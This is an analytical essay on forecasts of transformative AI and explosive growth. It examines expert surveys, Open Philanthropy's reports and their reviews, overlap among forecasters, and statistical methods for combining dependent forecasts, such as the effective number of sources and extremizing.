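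AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

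Each round asked about automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and respondents were asked to assume that science continues without serious disruption.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
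|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2116 or about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 survey has two dates for the automation of occupations. The median respondent expected a 50% chance in 100 years, while the paper's combined forecast gave about 120. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, another AI Impacts analysis, found that the method of combining answers also had a large effect on the 2023 results.

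Critics often point to the surveys' low response rates. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The survey team checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but it could only compare characteristics it could observe, not the opinions of people who never replied. The authors also think that the fourth round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

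### Every task, or every occupation?

If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks or earlier. In December 2024 it was 56 years later, and in 2022 the gap was more than a century. Portfolio reports that the authors do not know why the gap is so large.

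One possible explanation is that the questions bring different things to mind. Respondents who received the occupations version began by giving dates for several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and may then have pictured a job that would be hard to automate for a long time. "Every task" is more abstract and doesn't bring such a job to mind. This difference should have little effect on people who had already worked out a view on when AI would match human workers.

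The change of wording in the 2024 survey moved the median by 56 years, while progress in AI from 2016 to 2024 moved the answer about tasks by only 19 years. The dates therefore depend more on how the question is worded than on most of what happened in the field over that period.

Karnofsky used the answers about tasks, which gave about a 70% chance by 2100. If he had used the answers about occupations, the survey row of his table would have shown less than 50%. His own 2016 test for transformative AI, that it can do the jobs making up most of the world's employment, is easier to meet than automating every task or every occupation, so the dates from both questions are probably too late for it.

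A survey with this problem can still provide a little evidence. Suppose researchers would give a median before 2070 in 60% of the cases where transformative AI arrives this century and in 40% of the cases where it does not. Their answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 50% probability to 60%. These figures are illustrative, but a ratio close to one seems reasonable when answers depend so heavily on the wording. Increasing the sample from 352 to 2,778 makes the median more precise but does not correct an error that most respondents share.

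Changes in the forecast dates may be more informative than the dates themselves, because the questions stayed nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 66 years earlier. Both groups evidently saw something that made AI seem closer.

In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already existed, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the definition is weaker than AI Impacts', but when researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, the wording of a survey question could matter a lot.

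### What do the researchers know that the models leave out?

AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, four years before Cotra published her report and five before Davidson published his, so the respondents could not have taken their dates from either. Davidson, however, drew on the survey's dates to estimate the probability of explosive growth.

The rest is largely conjecture. Respondents may know things that formulas leave out, such as which approaches failed in unpublished work, or how far a good benchmark score is from a useful product. That knowledge would add to Cotra's forecast, which covers little besides computation. But the latest survey probably underrepresents the companies whose researchers have the most experience with very large training runs.

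Respondents may also have relied on the trends that Cotra projected. By 2016 many researchers had watched image recognition improve as developers trained larger models on faster chips. Anyone who extrapolated from that progress would have been making an informal version of her calculation. Later respondents could have read her report or seen its dates in the news. We cannot tell from the surveys how many respondents did either.

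The largest change in the tasks answer came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the median moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that period. The wider choice of venues could explain part of the move, but thousands of respondents probably reacted to the same product. Their reaction was reasonable, since ChatGPT's abilities were evidence about AI, but it means the survey shared a large piece of evidence with any other forecast made in 2023.

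Karnofsky opposed relying only on AI researchers. He compared it to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they understand part of the problem but forecasting is a different activity from building the technology. He used the survey mainly to show that his probabilities did not contradict the researchers', and it supports that limited claim, at least for the wording he chose.

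### The economists who expected ordinary growth

Economists who study long-run growth did not expect explosive growth. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen and colleagues asked experts for a likely range for average growth to 2100. Each expert gave at most a 10% chance that it would exceed 6% a year. The study's main estimate was that income per person would grow by 2.1% a year.

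An average over 90 years can stay low even if growth accelerates late in the period. If income per person grew at 2% a year from 2010 to 2090 and then at 30% for ten years, the average to 2100 would be only 4.8%. If the 30% growth began in 2085 instead, the average would pass 6%. The economists' answers are therefore compatible with explosive growth in the last fifteen years of the century, but they imply a low probability for Roodman's dates or Cotra's.

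Davidson's account of growth gives a reason to discount these forecasts. If AI able to replace workers would end steady growth, an economist who extends the past century's growth without considering such AI has in effect forecast growth assuming it does not arrive. Christensen and colleagues asked about growth, so their respondents never had to put a probability on AI. Some may have considered it and dismissed it, but the percentiles do not show which respondents did.

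This is a fair objection, but a similar one applies to the AI researchers. The economists may have neglected AI, and the gap between tasks and occupations suggests that many researchers had not thought carefully about automation as a whole. Neither group had a record of accurate forecasts over several decades. Davidson still used the researchers' dates as one source for the chance of AI, though with some caution. He worked out results for both wordings of their question, including the less favourable one.

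AI researchers know more about AI, and economists know more about how it would affect growth, which would justify treating the two groups somewhat differently. The right question for economists is then how fast the economy would grow if AI could replace workers. Christensen and colleagues did not ask this, so their survey can't settle the matter either way.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers whether global technological progress would increase dramatically after machines outperformed people at every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that it would within two years and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The survey also presented an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Only 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct,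 and 50% thought it was unlikely to be.

These answers get much less attention than the dates, but they matter for Cotra's premise that AI able to do human work would speed up growth within a couple of years. The researchers whose dates seem to support her forecast mostly doubted that such a rapid change would follow. Technological progress differs from economic output, though, and the respondents were answering outside their field. Still, anyone who discounts their answers because they aren't economists should give more weight to the economists' doubts about rapid growth.

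The two groups may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose an economist puts a 10% chance on explosive growth beginning by 2085 and accepts the researchers' 70% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2100. If we ignore the difference in dates, the economist must think such machines would have about a one in seven chance of causing explosive growth. An economist with the same 10% forecast who accepts Davidson's figure of one in three for that step must put the chance of developing such machines at 30%. We can't tell from the surveys which of these views the economists held.

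### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, as well as experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

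Multiplying the 80% by the even chance of arrival by 2050 gives a chance of roughly 40% by that year, though medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other. This is still much higher than the 13% median that superforecasters gave for AGI by 2070 in the 2022 tournament, which the same institute ran. The definitions differ, and the superforecasters may not be the same people, but the definitions don't easily explain such a large gap, especially since the newer one is strict.

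Agreement between superforecasters and AI researchers would have been stronger evidence in 2022, when the superforecasters were unconvinced. By 2026 both groups had seen several more years of AI progress, and both could read the published forecasts. Their opinions may have converged because the evidence became clear or because the newer forecasts drew on older ones. But Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of AI companies do, so the experts aren't simply adopting the companies' views.

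These results are about AI, so they cannot replace a survey of economists on explosive growth. The superforecasters of 2022 thought rapid growth was much less likely than AGI, and a panel that gave AGI an 80% chance could likewise still give 30% growth a low chance.

### What the outside reviewers checked

Open Philanthropy published outside reviews of its staff's reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and academics who work on uncertainty or probability reviewed his report on semi-informative priors. Karnofsky says that some reviews contained significant disagreements, but that none showed a report contradicting a clear expert consensus.

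Other reports received less scrutiny. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation had an earlier review that Open Philanthropy had not designed for publication, although Open Philanthropy did release notes from more than 20 conversations with experts. Luke Muehlhauser's study of past AI forecasts had no external review. Roodman's paper, whose model produced the only dates in the growth row of Karnofsky's table (2043 to 2065), also had none, although Davidson's reviewed report covers much of the same analysis.

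A favourable review makes a report more credible by lowering the chance that it contains a serious mistake. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of such a mistake, and a reviewer would find half of all serious mistakes and never raise a false alarm. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls to 25%. But the review does not add a second forecast of transformative AI. If the reviewer shares the report's premises, the review may not even lower the chance that those premises are wrong.

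Each group of reviewers also examined a different report. A machine learning researcher can judge Cotra's training estimates, but is less able to judge whether the resulting AI would make the economy grow ten times faster. An economist can judge Davidson's growth models, but has to rely on someone else's forecast of when AI will arrive. The connections between the reports are therefore harder to review than the reports themselves, and the reports can still rely on one another even if each was reviewed well. Reviewers would have checked those connections only if they went far enough beyond their own subject.

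Karnofsky describes the whole effort as an attempt to find out whether the hypothesis was wrong. He and his colleagues first discussed the main arguments with AI researchers and economists, but could not state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. They then wrote the reports and paid for reviews, and he found that the hypothesis survived.

The idea's survival is evidence for it only if good objections would probably have appeared. Karnofsky himself asks whether the people with the strongest objections might find the idea too silly to answer. He tried to solve this by publicising the idea so that more critics would take it seriously. That is a sensible way to find objections later, but it doesn't make the earlier lack of objections stronger evidence.

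### A small circle of forecasters

Six of the nine main pieces in Karnofsky's table came from Open Philanthropy, and its researchers commented on one another's drafts. The expert survey was not one of the six, but Grace, who led it, also commented on drafts. This isn't improper, since researchers naturally ask knowledgeable colleagues to catch mistakes, and the field had few other people to ask.

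Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three influential people who have become more alarmed about AI: Cotra, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Christiano advised Cotra on her report, and the article mentions that the two are married. Kokotajlo says his own forecasts built on her work. Their warnings may be right, but they don't count as three separate discoveries.

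Some of the ideas have since reached a much wider group. Davidson co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper shows that prominent scientists now take the subject seriously, but its conclusions cannot serve as an outside check on Davidson's because he helped write it.

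A 2023 review by Epoch compared published forecasts and combined them using its staff's weights. One reader saw a severe "echo chamber effect" among the forecasts. The reader said that Karnofsky and Cotra had influenced each other heavily in conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, had already taken biological anchors into account. Cotra had also used her own judgement to weight her anchors. The reader preferred to give much more weight to methods such as semi-informative priors.

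The review's results are compatible with this complaint. Biological anchors gave a median of 2052 and Samotsvety 2043, while the median from semi-informative priors was later than 2100. The judgement-based forecasts were closer to Cotra's model than to Davidson's. Samotsvety's forecasters may have relied on her report, which would explain the similarity. But skilled forecasters might also have examined both methods and found hers more convincing, or reached similar dates from evidence about AI that Davidson deliberately left out.

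Giving more weight to semi-informative priors only partly solves the problem. Davidson developed them at the same organisation, and his combined estimate relies partly on Cotra's data. The version that counts only calendar years avoids her data, but it comes from the same group and ignores most of what is known about AI.

Karnofsky concedes that the discussion is insular but replies that waiting for a mature field of experts could take too long. He accepts some risk of self-delusion so that he can act when it matters most. His argument is about what to do under uncertainty, so someone can accept it, spend money on AI safety now, and still think that the agreement among the reports deserves less weight than he gave it.

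### Copied conclusions and copied models

People can agree because each has good evidence, or because they have heard one another's conclusions. Economists call an extreme form of the second case an information cascade. Suppose the town from the railway example has no idea whether its line will open on time and asks several advisers in turn. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and hears the earlier advisers' answers but not their clues. An adviser who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own clue.

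If the first two advisers say yes, the third should say yes even if her clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. She would have said yes whatever her clue was, so the fourth learns nothing from her answer and should also say yes, as should everyone after that. A hundred advisers would then provide only as much evidence as the first two. A run of early noes likewise leads everyone after it to say no, and the group eventually settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A majority vote of 100 advisers who had not heard one another would almost never be wrong.

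Karnofsky's description of his early views partly resembles this. He says that he and his colleagues had vague ideas, "mostly or perhaps entirely picked up from other people", and often relied on their impressions of what people who had thought hard about a subject believed. Those views may have affected which questions Open Philanthropy studied. In one documented case, Cotra was interested in checking Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10%.

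The later reports fit the cascade model much less well. A cascade depends on people seeing others' conclusions but not their evidence, whereas Cotra and Davidson published hundreds of pages of reasoning and invited readers to change the inputs. Their probabilities for 2100 were also 60 percentage points apart, and would have been closer if the later forecaster had simply deferred to the earlier one.

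However, publishing a model can spread its premises even among people who disagree about the result. In a recent online argument about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs on AI, Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he considered right, and getting a median of about 2030 instead of her 2050. He had earlier urged forecasters to derive their dates from variations of her model rather than average it with projections of economic growth. Anyone who follows that advice depends on her assumption that computation is the main thing to forecast, whatever date they get.

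In the same argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of biological anchors, asked what the model contributed if it could produce either 2030 or 2050. He suspected that forecasters started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part. He was recalling only his own practice, so his account cannot show how others used the model. But it describes one way that conversations and prior beliefs can affect a forecast that looks like a calculation.

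Yudkowsky also said that Open Philanthropy had ignored his criticism of Cotra's method, and he blamed the organisation for sponsoring and citing her report. Another participant thought he was exaggerating how attached the organisation was to her dates, and recalled Cotra mentioning that advisers she respected expected transformative AI sooner. Within two years, she had moved her own median ten years earlier. That revision is hard to explain if Open Philanthropy was only protecting an agreed answer. But it doesn't show that the organisation gave outside critics a fair hearing, because Cotra could have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to their criticism.

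Yudkowsky complained that the group's dates were too late, while sceptics who call the group an echo chamber usually suspect the dates were too early. Shared colleagues and a shared model could produce either mistake. The overlap is therefore a reason to be less certain of the date, but not by itself a reason to move it earlier or later.

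## How should forecasts that depend on one another be combined?

Suppose the town in the railway example starts by giving the line a 20% chance of opening on time, and the engineer and the accountant each study it and put the chance at 50%. Averaging their figures gives 50%, which is right if they read the same documents. But if they found separate evidence, the town should reach 80%, as it did when the accountant worked independently. The reported probabilities are the same in both cases, so the town cannot combine them correctly without knowing how much the evidence overlaps.

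Jacobs reviews two approaches in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*. In updating, a decision maker treats each expert's opinion as data and revises her own prior by Bayes' theorem. In pooling, she merges the opinions by a fixed rule, such as a weighted average.

Updating on a forecast is right when someone can say what it adds to what they already know, and how likely the forecaster would have been to say the same thing if the hypothesis were false. Pooling suits complete opinions better when they can't see or separate the evidence behind those opinions. It is also more cautious, because an average never goes beyond the most extreme opinion in the group. But averaging also means that two forecasters with separate evidence count for no more than one.

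### How much are overlapping sources worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Their result uses the correlation r between two sources' errors. It is 0 if one error gives no clue to the other, and 1 if both sources always miss by the same amount in the same direction. For n equally accurate sources with the same r between every pair:

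effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose that several engineers predict the month in which the line will open, and each is typically wrong by 12 months. The variance of each prediction is the square of this typical error, or 144. If the errors are independent, the average of n predictions has a variance of 144/n. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is 144/n × (1 + (n − 1) × r). The average of n correlated predictions is therefore as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones.

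The average of four independent engineers is typically wrong by 6 months. At r = 0.5, four engineers count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent ones, and their average is typically wrong by about 9.5 months. As the town hires more engineers, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2, but never exceeds it. The typical error therefore stays above 8 months, because averaging doesn't remove the mistakes that the engineers share.

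| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

We can also apply the formula to likelihood ratios if the evidence behaves like a noisy measurement, with a higher average when the hypothesis is true and the same spread either way. If each source has a likelihood ratio of L, their combined ratio is L raised to the power of the effective number of sources. The engineer and the accountant each have a ratio of 4, and at r = 0.5 they count as 1.33 independent sources. Their combined ratio is about 6.3, which raises the probability in the town example from 20% to 61%, close to the 60% it reached when the accountant copied the engineer half the time.

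The formula assumes that the forecasts are equally accurate and equally correlated, and that their errors follow a bell curve. Clemen and Winkler focused on the bell curve because it makes the problem tractable and is often a reasonable approximation. Forecasts of transformative AI fit these assumptions poorly. For example, we have no reason to think that Cotra's and Davidson's methods are equally accurate.

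A less accurate source can still be the better one to add if it makes different mistakes. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a 1978 result by Hogarth that measures accuracy by the correlation between a forecaster's figures and the outcomes. Suppose three forecasters each have an accuracy of 0.5, and their forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Their average has an accuracy of 0.54. Adding a fourth forecaster just like them leaves it at 0.54, but adding one with an accuracy of only 0.4, whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with the others', raises it to 0.60. By this reasoning, growth evidence could be worth consulting even if it is a worse guide to AI than biological anchors are, provided the version used does not already contain an AI forecast.

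### Why the correlation is a guess

A weather service can measure r because it can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. Transformative AI is a single event that has not happened, so nobody knows any forecaster's error. Past records would help only if the forecasters had used similar methods on many other technologies, but Cotra and Davidson built their methods for this question.

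Experts in other fields tend to agree closely. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages after receiving the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. We can't just use these figures as r, though, because forecasters who were all accurate would also agree closely.

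Someone therefore has to judge the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared ways of asking people to do this. Asking directly for a correlation gave less variable answers than the other methods, and averaging the answers from several methods could improve them. Experience with the quantities being judged also helped somewhat, but nobody has experience of predicting transformative AI and finding out whether they were right.

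The result depends heavily on the guess for r. Suppose that four sources each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and the starting probability is 50%. The probability rises to 94% if the sources are independent, to 85% if r = 0.2, and to only 69% if r = 0.8. Someone who thinks that r is between 0.2 and 0.8 can't defend an exact figure, but can reject 94% as too high.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

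The simplest pooling rule is the linear average. If an engineer gives the line a 20% chance of opening on time and a safety inspector gives it 1%, their average is 10.5%. This is the right answer if exactly one of them is correct and the town has no idea which. The engineer might have assumed that an old tunnel is safe to use, while the inspector assumed that it is not. If both assumptions are equally likely, the overall chance is half of 20% plus half of 1%.

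The geometric mean of odds for two forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds. Odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 99 multiply to 1 to 396, and the square root is about 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%. This rule responds more to confident forecasts than the linear average does. If the inspector had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the geometric result would have fallen to 1.6%, while the linear average would still have been about 10%.

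The geometric mean also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose that everyone learns something with a likelihood ratio of 4. The town gets 17% if the engineer and the inspector revise their figures and the town pools them again, and also if it revises the old pooled figure directly. With linear averages, the first method gives 27% and the second gives 32%. The geometric mean is therefore a sensible default for combining overall opinions, but it doesn't protect against an inspector who is confident and wrong.

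### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than one. If four advisers all give the line a 70% chance, their pooled odds are 7 to 3. Raising these to the power of 2 gives 49 to 9, or 84%.

This makes sense if each adviser has different information. Suppose that all four started at 50%, and each moved to 70% after finding separate evidence. If they had shared their evidence, they would have multiplied four ratios of 7 to 3 and reached 97%. Averaging their forecasts gives only 70%, because each forecast reflects only one adviser's evidence. The right power is then 4. If they had all read the same survey of the route, sharing their evidence would have changed nothing, and the right power would be 1. Between these extremes, and under the same assumptions as before, the right power is the effective number of sources.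 At r = 0.5 it is 1.6, which gives about 80%.

Satopää and colleagues tested extremizing in 2014 on some 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about geopolitics. The geometric mean of the odds did better than the linear average, and raising that mean to a power to make it more extreme did best. But they could choose the power that worked best after the answers were known. Their forecasters may also have had more varied information than people who forecast transformative AI, many of whom have read the same few reports. Extremizing those people's forecasts would make the result more confident without adding evidence.

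The usual method also assumes that everyone started from 50%. Suppose that two forecasters started from the railway's 20% and each found separate evidence that raised the chance to 40%. Together, their evidence justifies 64%. But 40% is below 50%, so raising the pooled odds to the power of 2 lowers the estimate to 31%. We can avoid this mistake by pushing the forecast away from the starting probability instead of from 50%, but forecasters disagree about what the starting probability for transformative AI should be.

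### One model, with each premise in it once

A forecaster can build a joint model that includes the shared premise as a separate uncertainty, instead of guessing a correlation. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the government will keep funding the railway. A funded line has a 40% chance of opening on time, and an unfunded one is always late. The engineer and the accountant both assume the funding is safe and judge everything else about the project. Each approves 80% of the lines that would open on time if funded and 20% of the others.

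If funding is not treated as a separate uncertainty, one adviser's approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Multiplying by that ratio once gives the right probability, but multiplying again for each further approval counts the funding assumption as if every adviser had checked it.

| Advisers who approve | Multiplying the ratios | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 73% | 64% |
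| 4 | 95% | 70% |

In the joint model, the advisers' approvals change only the chance that the line will be punctual if it is funded. The result cannot exceed 70%, however many advisers approve, because none of them has looked at the funding. To get a higher figure, the town would have to ask someone at the finance ministry.

A joint model of transformative AI would include the future price of computation as a single variable that affects both Cotra's forecast and the part of Davidson's priors that uses her price trend. If prices stopped falling, both would change together. The model would also have a single variable for whether AI that can replace workers would cause explosive growth, and it would count the long-run growth record once, no matter how many people had fitted curves to it.

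Building such a model takes many more judgements than averaging does, because the modeller needs a probability for each premise and separate forecasts for when the premise is true and when it is false. The model also corrects only for overlaps the modeller has noticed. If the engineer and the accountant both trust the same faulty map and nobody lists the map as a premise, the joint model will be overconfident too.

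### Karnofsky's case for many perspectives

Seven years before his posts on AI timelines, Karnofsky explained why he distrusted relying on one large model. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes sequence thinking as reasoning of the form "A, and B, and C; therefore X". His example is Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. The argument depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson considers 50-80% likely. If the true probability of one of them were 1 in 100,000, the calculation would be completely wrong.

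A person using cluster thinking considers a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighs their conclusions against one another. Karnofsky limits how much an uncertain perspective can influence the decision, whatever it implies. For example, if a shaky argument implied that animal welfare was 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, he would give it no more weight than if the figure were ten.

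He argues that successful prediction systems work this way, and that one missing step then does less damage. He still values sequence thinking for developing and criticising ideas, because other people can see each step. He claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, and that people can often make them without settling what they believe about each question. His argument therefore supports funding work on AI risk better than it supports any particular probability of transformative AI.

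Karnofsky expressed the idea mathematically in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). In its simplest version, each model's weight is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. Nick Beckstead, commenting on the GiveWell post, applied this to two models, one with an estimate of 1,000 and an uncertainty of 10, the other with an estimate of 10,000 and an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is about 1,089, because the less certain model gets a hundredth of the other's weight.

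### Does limiting each weight deal with overlap?

The limit protects against one perspective that is badly wrong, but not against several that share a mistake. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, imagined someone who has two models, A and B, and then notices a slight variation of A. Adding the variation can change the combined answer considerably, even though the person has learned almost nothing.

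Suppose A gives a date of 2050 and B gives 2090, with equal uncertainty. Their average is 2070. Adding a near-copy of A that also gives 2050 moves the average to 2063. The limit doesn't prevent this, because each model stays within its own allowance. It can make the problem worse, since someone who divides one argument into five versions gets five allowances.

Karnofsky agreed in July 2014 that his simplified model implicitly assumed independence, "which isn't right", and that it exaggerated how much each additional model helped. He thought the best solution was to keep track of the correlations. Colin Rust later posted a formula that does so, and Karnofsky added a note to his page that the simple version assumes uncorrelated models. If A and its near-copy have a correlation of 0.9 and B is independent of both, Rust's formula gives the pair about half the total weight and moves the date back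 to within a year of 2070.

A cluster thinker could cap the combined weight of a group of related perspectives even without knowing exactly how correlated they are. Roodman's projection, Hanson's growth modes and Davidson's growth multiplier model would then share one cap, since they rely on the same kind of historical series.

Beckstead also worried about what happens when a critic refutes one argument out of ten. If any of the other nine use the premise that the critic refuted, they are weaker too. He recommended rechecking the other arguments whenever one is seriously damaged.

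### Epoch's averages

In Epoch AI's 2023 review, eight staff members weighted five forecasting models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially correct.

| Model | Average weight | Chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 21% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 88% |
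| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 15% |

The phase transitions model estimates when the economy will next move to a much faster mode of growth. Whole brain emulation means simulating a human brain in detail. The insights-based model extrapolates from the rate of past discoveries in AI. The weighted linear average of all five forecasts was 54% by 2100. Averaging the percentages in the table directly gives 51%; Epoch's figure differs because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging.

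Epoch combined another five forecasts, which rested on people's overall judgement, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The forecasts came from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky, and the combined probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 88%.

Epoch warns that the combined model forecasts are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the aggregation method. But for 2100, the method explains very little of the gap between the models' 54% and the judgement-based forecasts' 88%. The geometric mean of the models' percentages is 51%, and the linear average of the judgement-based forecasts is 85%. The method matters somewhat more for 2050, when the models' linear average is 29% and their geometric mean is 24%.

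The weights make a much larger difference. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave them 0.83. The models' average for 2100 would be about 33% using only the first person's weights and about 69% using only the second's.

Epoch averaged the models linearly because each starts from different assumptions. It multiplied the chance that each model's assumptions are true by the chance of transformative AI given those assumptions, then added the results. This is valid if exactly one set of assumptions is true. But Cotra's assumptions about computation could be true alongside Davidson's about how often ambitious research succeeds, and Davidson borrowed some of hers. Averaging the two also treats his prior as an alternative to her forecast instead of a starting point for it.

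Epoch left out Roodman's paper because it contains no explicit forecast of AI. It still included growth evidence through the phase transitions model, which builds on Hanson's work and needs a further assumption about whether AI will cause the next transition. Including this model lowered the direct average of the models' percentages from 57% to 51%. Roodman's curve puts nearly all its probability of explosive growth before 2100. If Epoch had treated that as a forecast of transformative AI and used it in place of the phase transitions model, with the same weight of 0.16, the average would have been about 64%. Whether growth evidence raises or lowers the result therefore depends on which growth model the reviewer includes.

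The reader who saw an echo chamber among these forecasts also asked Epoch whether its weights already corrected for it. The published method has no such correction. Staff members judged how far to trust each forecast, which reduces the influence of methods they consider weak, but they did not estimate how much any two forecasts had in common. Averaging does keep the result from exceeding the highest individual forecast, even when the forecasts agree. In the discussion of Karnofsky's model, Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that the geometric mean already assumes high dependence, whereas multiplying the forecasts together assumes independence.

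Neither rule stops one piece of work from being counted several times. Among the judgement-based forecasts, Cotra's personal estimate, which she derived from an updated version of her own model, had a weight of 0.17. Karnofsky's, which also drew on her report, had 0.12. If the forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety also relied on her report, most of the weight behind the 88% came from forecasts that it influenced. The 88% would then not independently confirm Cotra's 78%, although it may also reflect evidence that none of the models included.

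## Did Open Philanthropy's estimate count the same evidence twice?

Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 is well below what he would have got by taking the survey and biological anchors at face value and multiplying them as independent evidence. He says he relied mainly on biological anchors and then lowered the result to allow for a burden of proof. The overlap between the sources may have distorted his view of which other estimates were reasonable more than it distorted his own estimate, especially for 2036.

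### Multiplying the published figures

Suppose a reader starts from Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100, or odds of 1 to 4. Moving from there to the survey's 70% takes a likelihood ratio of about 9.3, and moving to the 80% from biological anchors takes a ratio of 16. If the survey and biological anchors are conditionally independent, the reader multiplies the starting odds by both ratios and gets about 37 to 1, or 97%.

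If the two forecasts overlap, their combined ratio should be less than the full product of about 149. The formula for the effective number of sources reduces it to about 23 at a correlation of 0.6, which gives a probability of 85%. This formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and that their errors follow a bell curve. As the correlation approaches 1, the ratio falls to about 12 and the probability to 75%, which is between the two original forecasts.

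The same calculation works for earlier dates. Karnofsky lists no biological anchors figure for 2060 and only a lower limit for 2036, so the table below uses his 50% for 2055 and Cotra's best guess of 18% for 2036.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors (starting point) | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | 18% | 50% | 80% |
| Combined, independent | 39% | 87% | 97% |
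| Combined, correlation of 0.6 | 23% | 62% | 85% |
| Combined, correlation close to 1 | 19% | 50% | 75% |
| Karnofsky's estimate | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

For 2060, Karnofsky's estimate matches the result for almost complete overlap. For 2100, his estimate is lower than every combined figure and lower than the estimates from both the survey and biological anchors. His figure for 2036 is only a lower limit, so comparing it with the others is not very informative.

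The exercise is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation and the three sources forecast slightly different events. The likelihood ratios also assume that the survey respondents and Cotra would each have said 20% without their evidence about AI. If they would have said 50%, the ratios fall to 2.3 and 4. Multiplying those as if they were independent raises a 20% probability to 70%, close to Karnofsky's two thirds. The arithmetic therefore rules out only one particular mistake, and Karnofsky's own description of his reasoning is better evidence of what he did.

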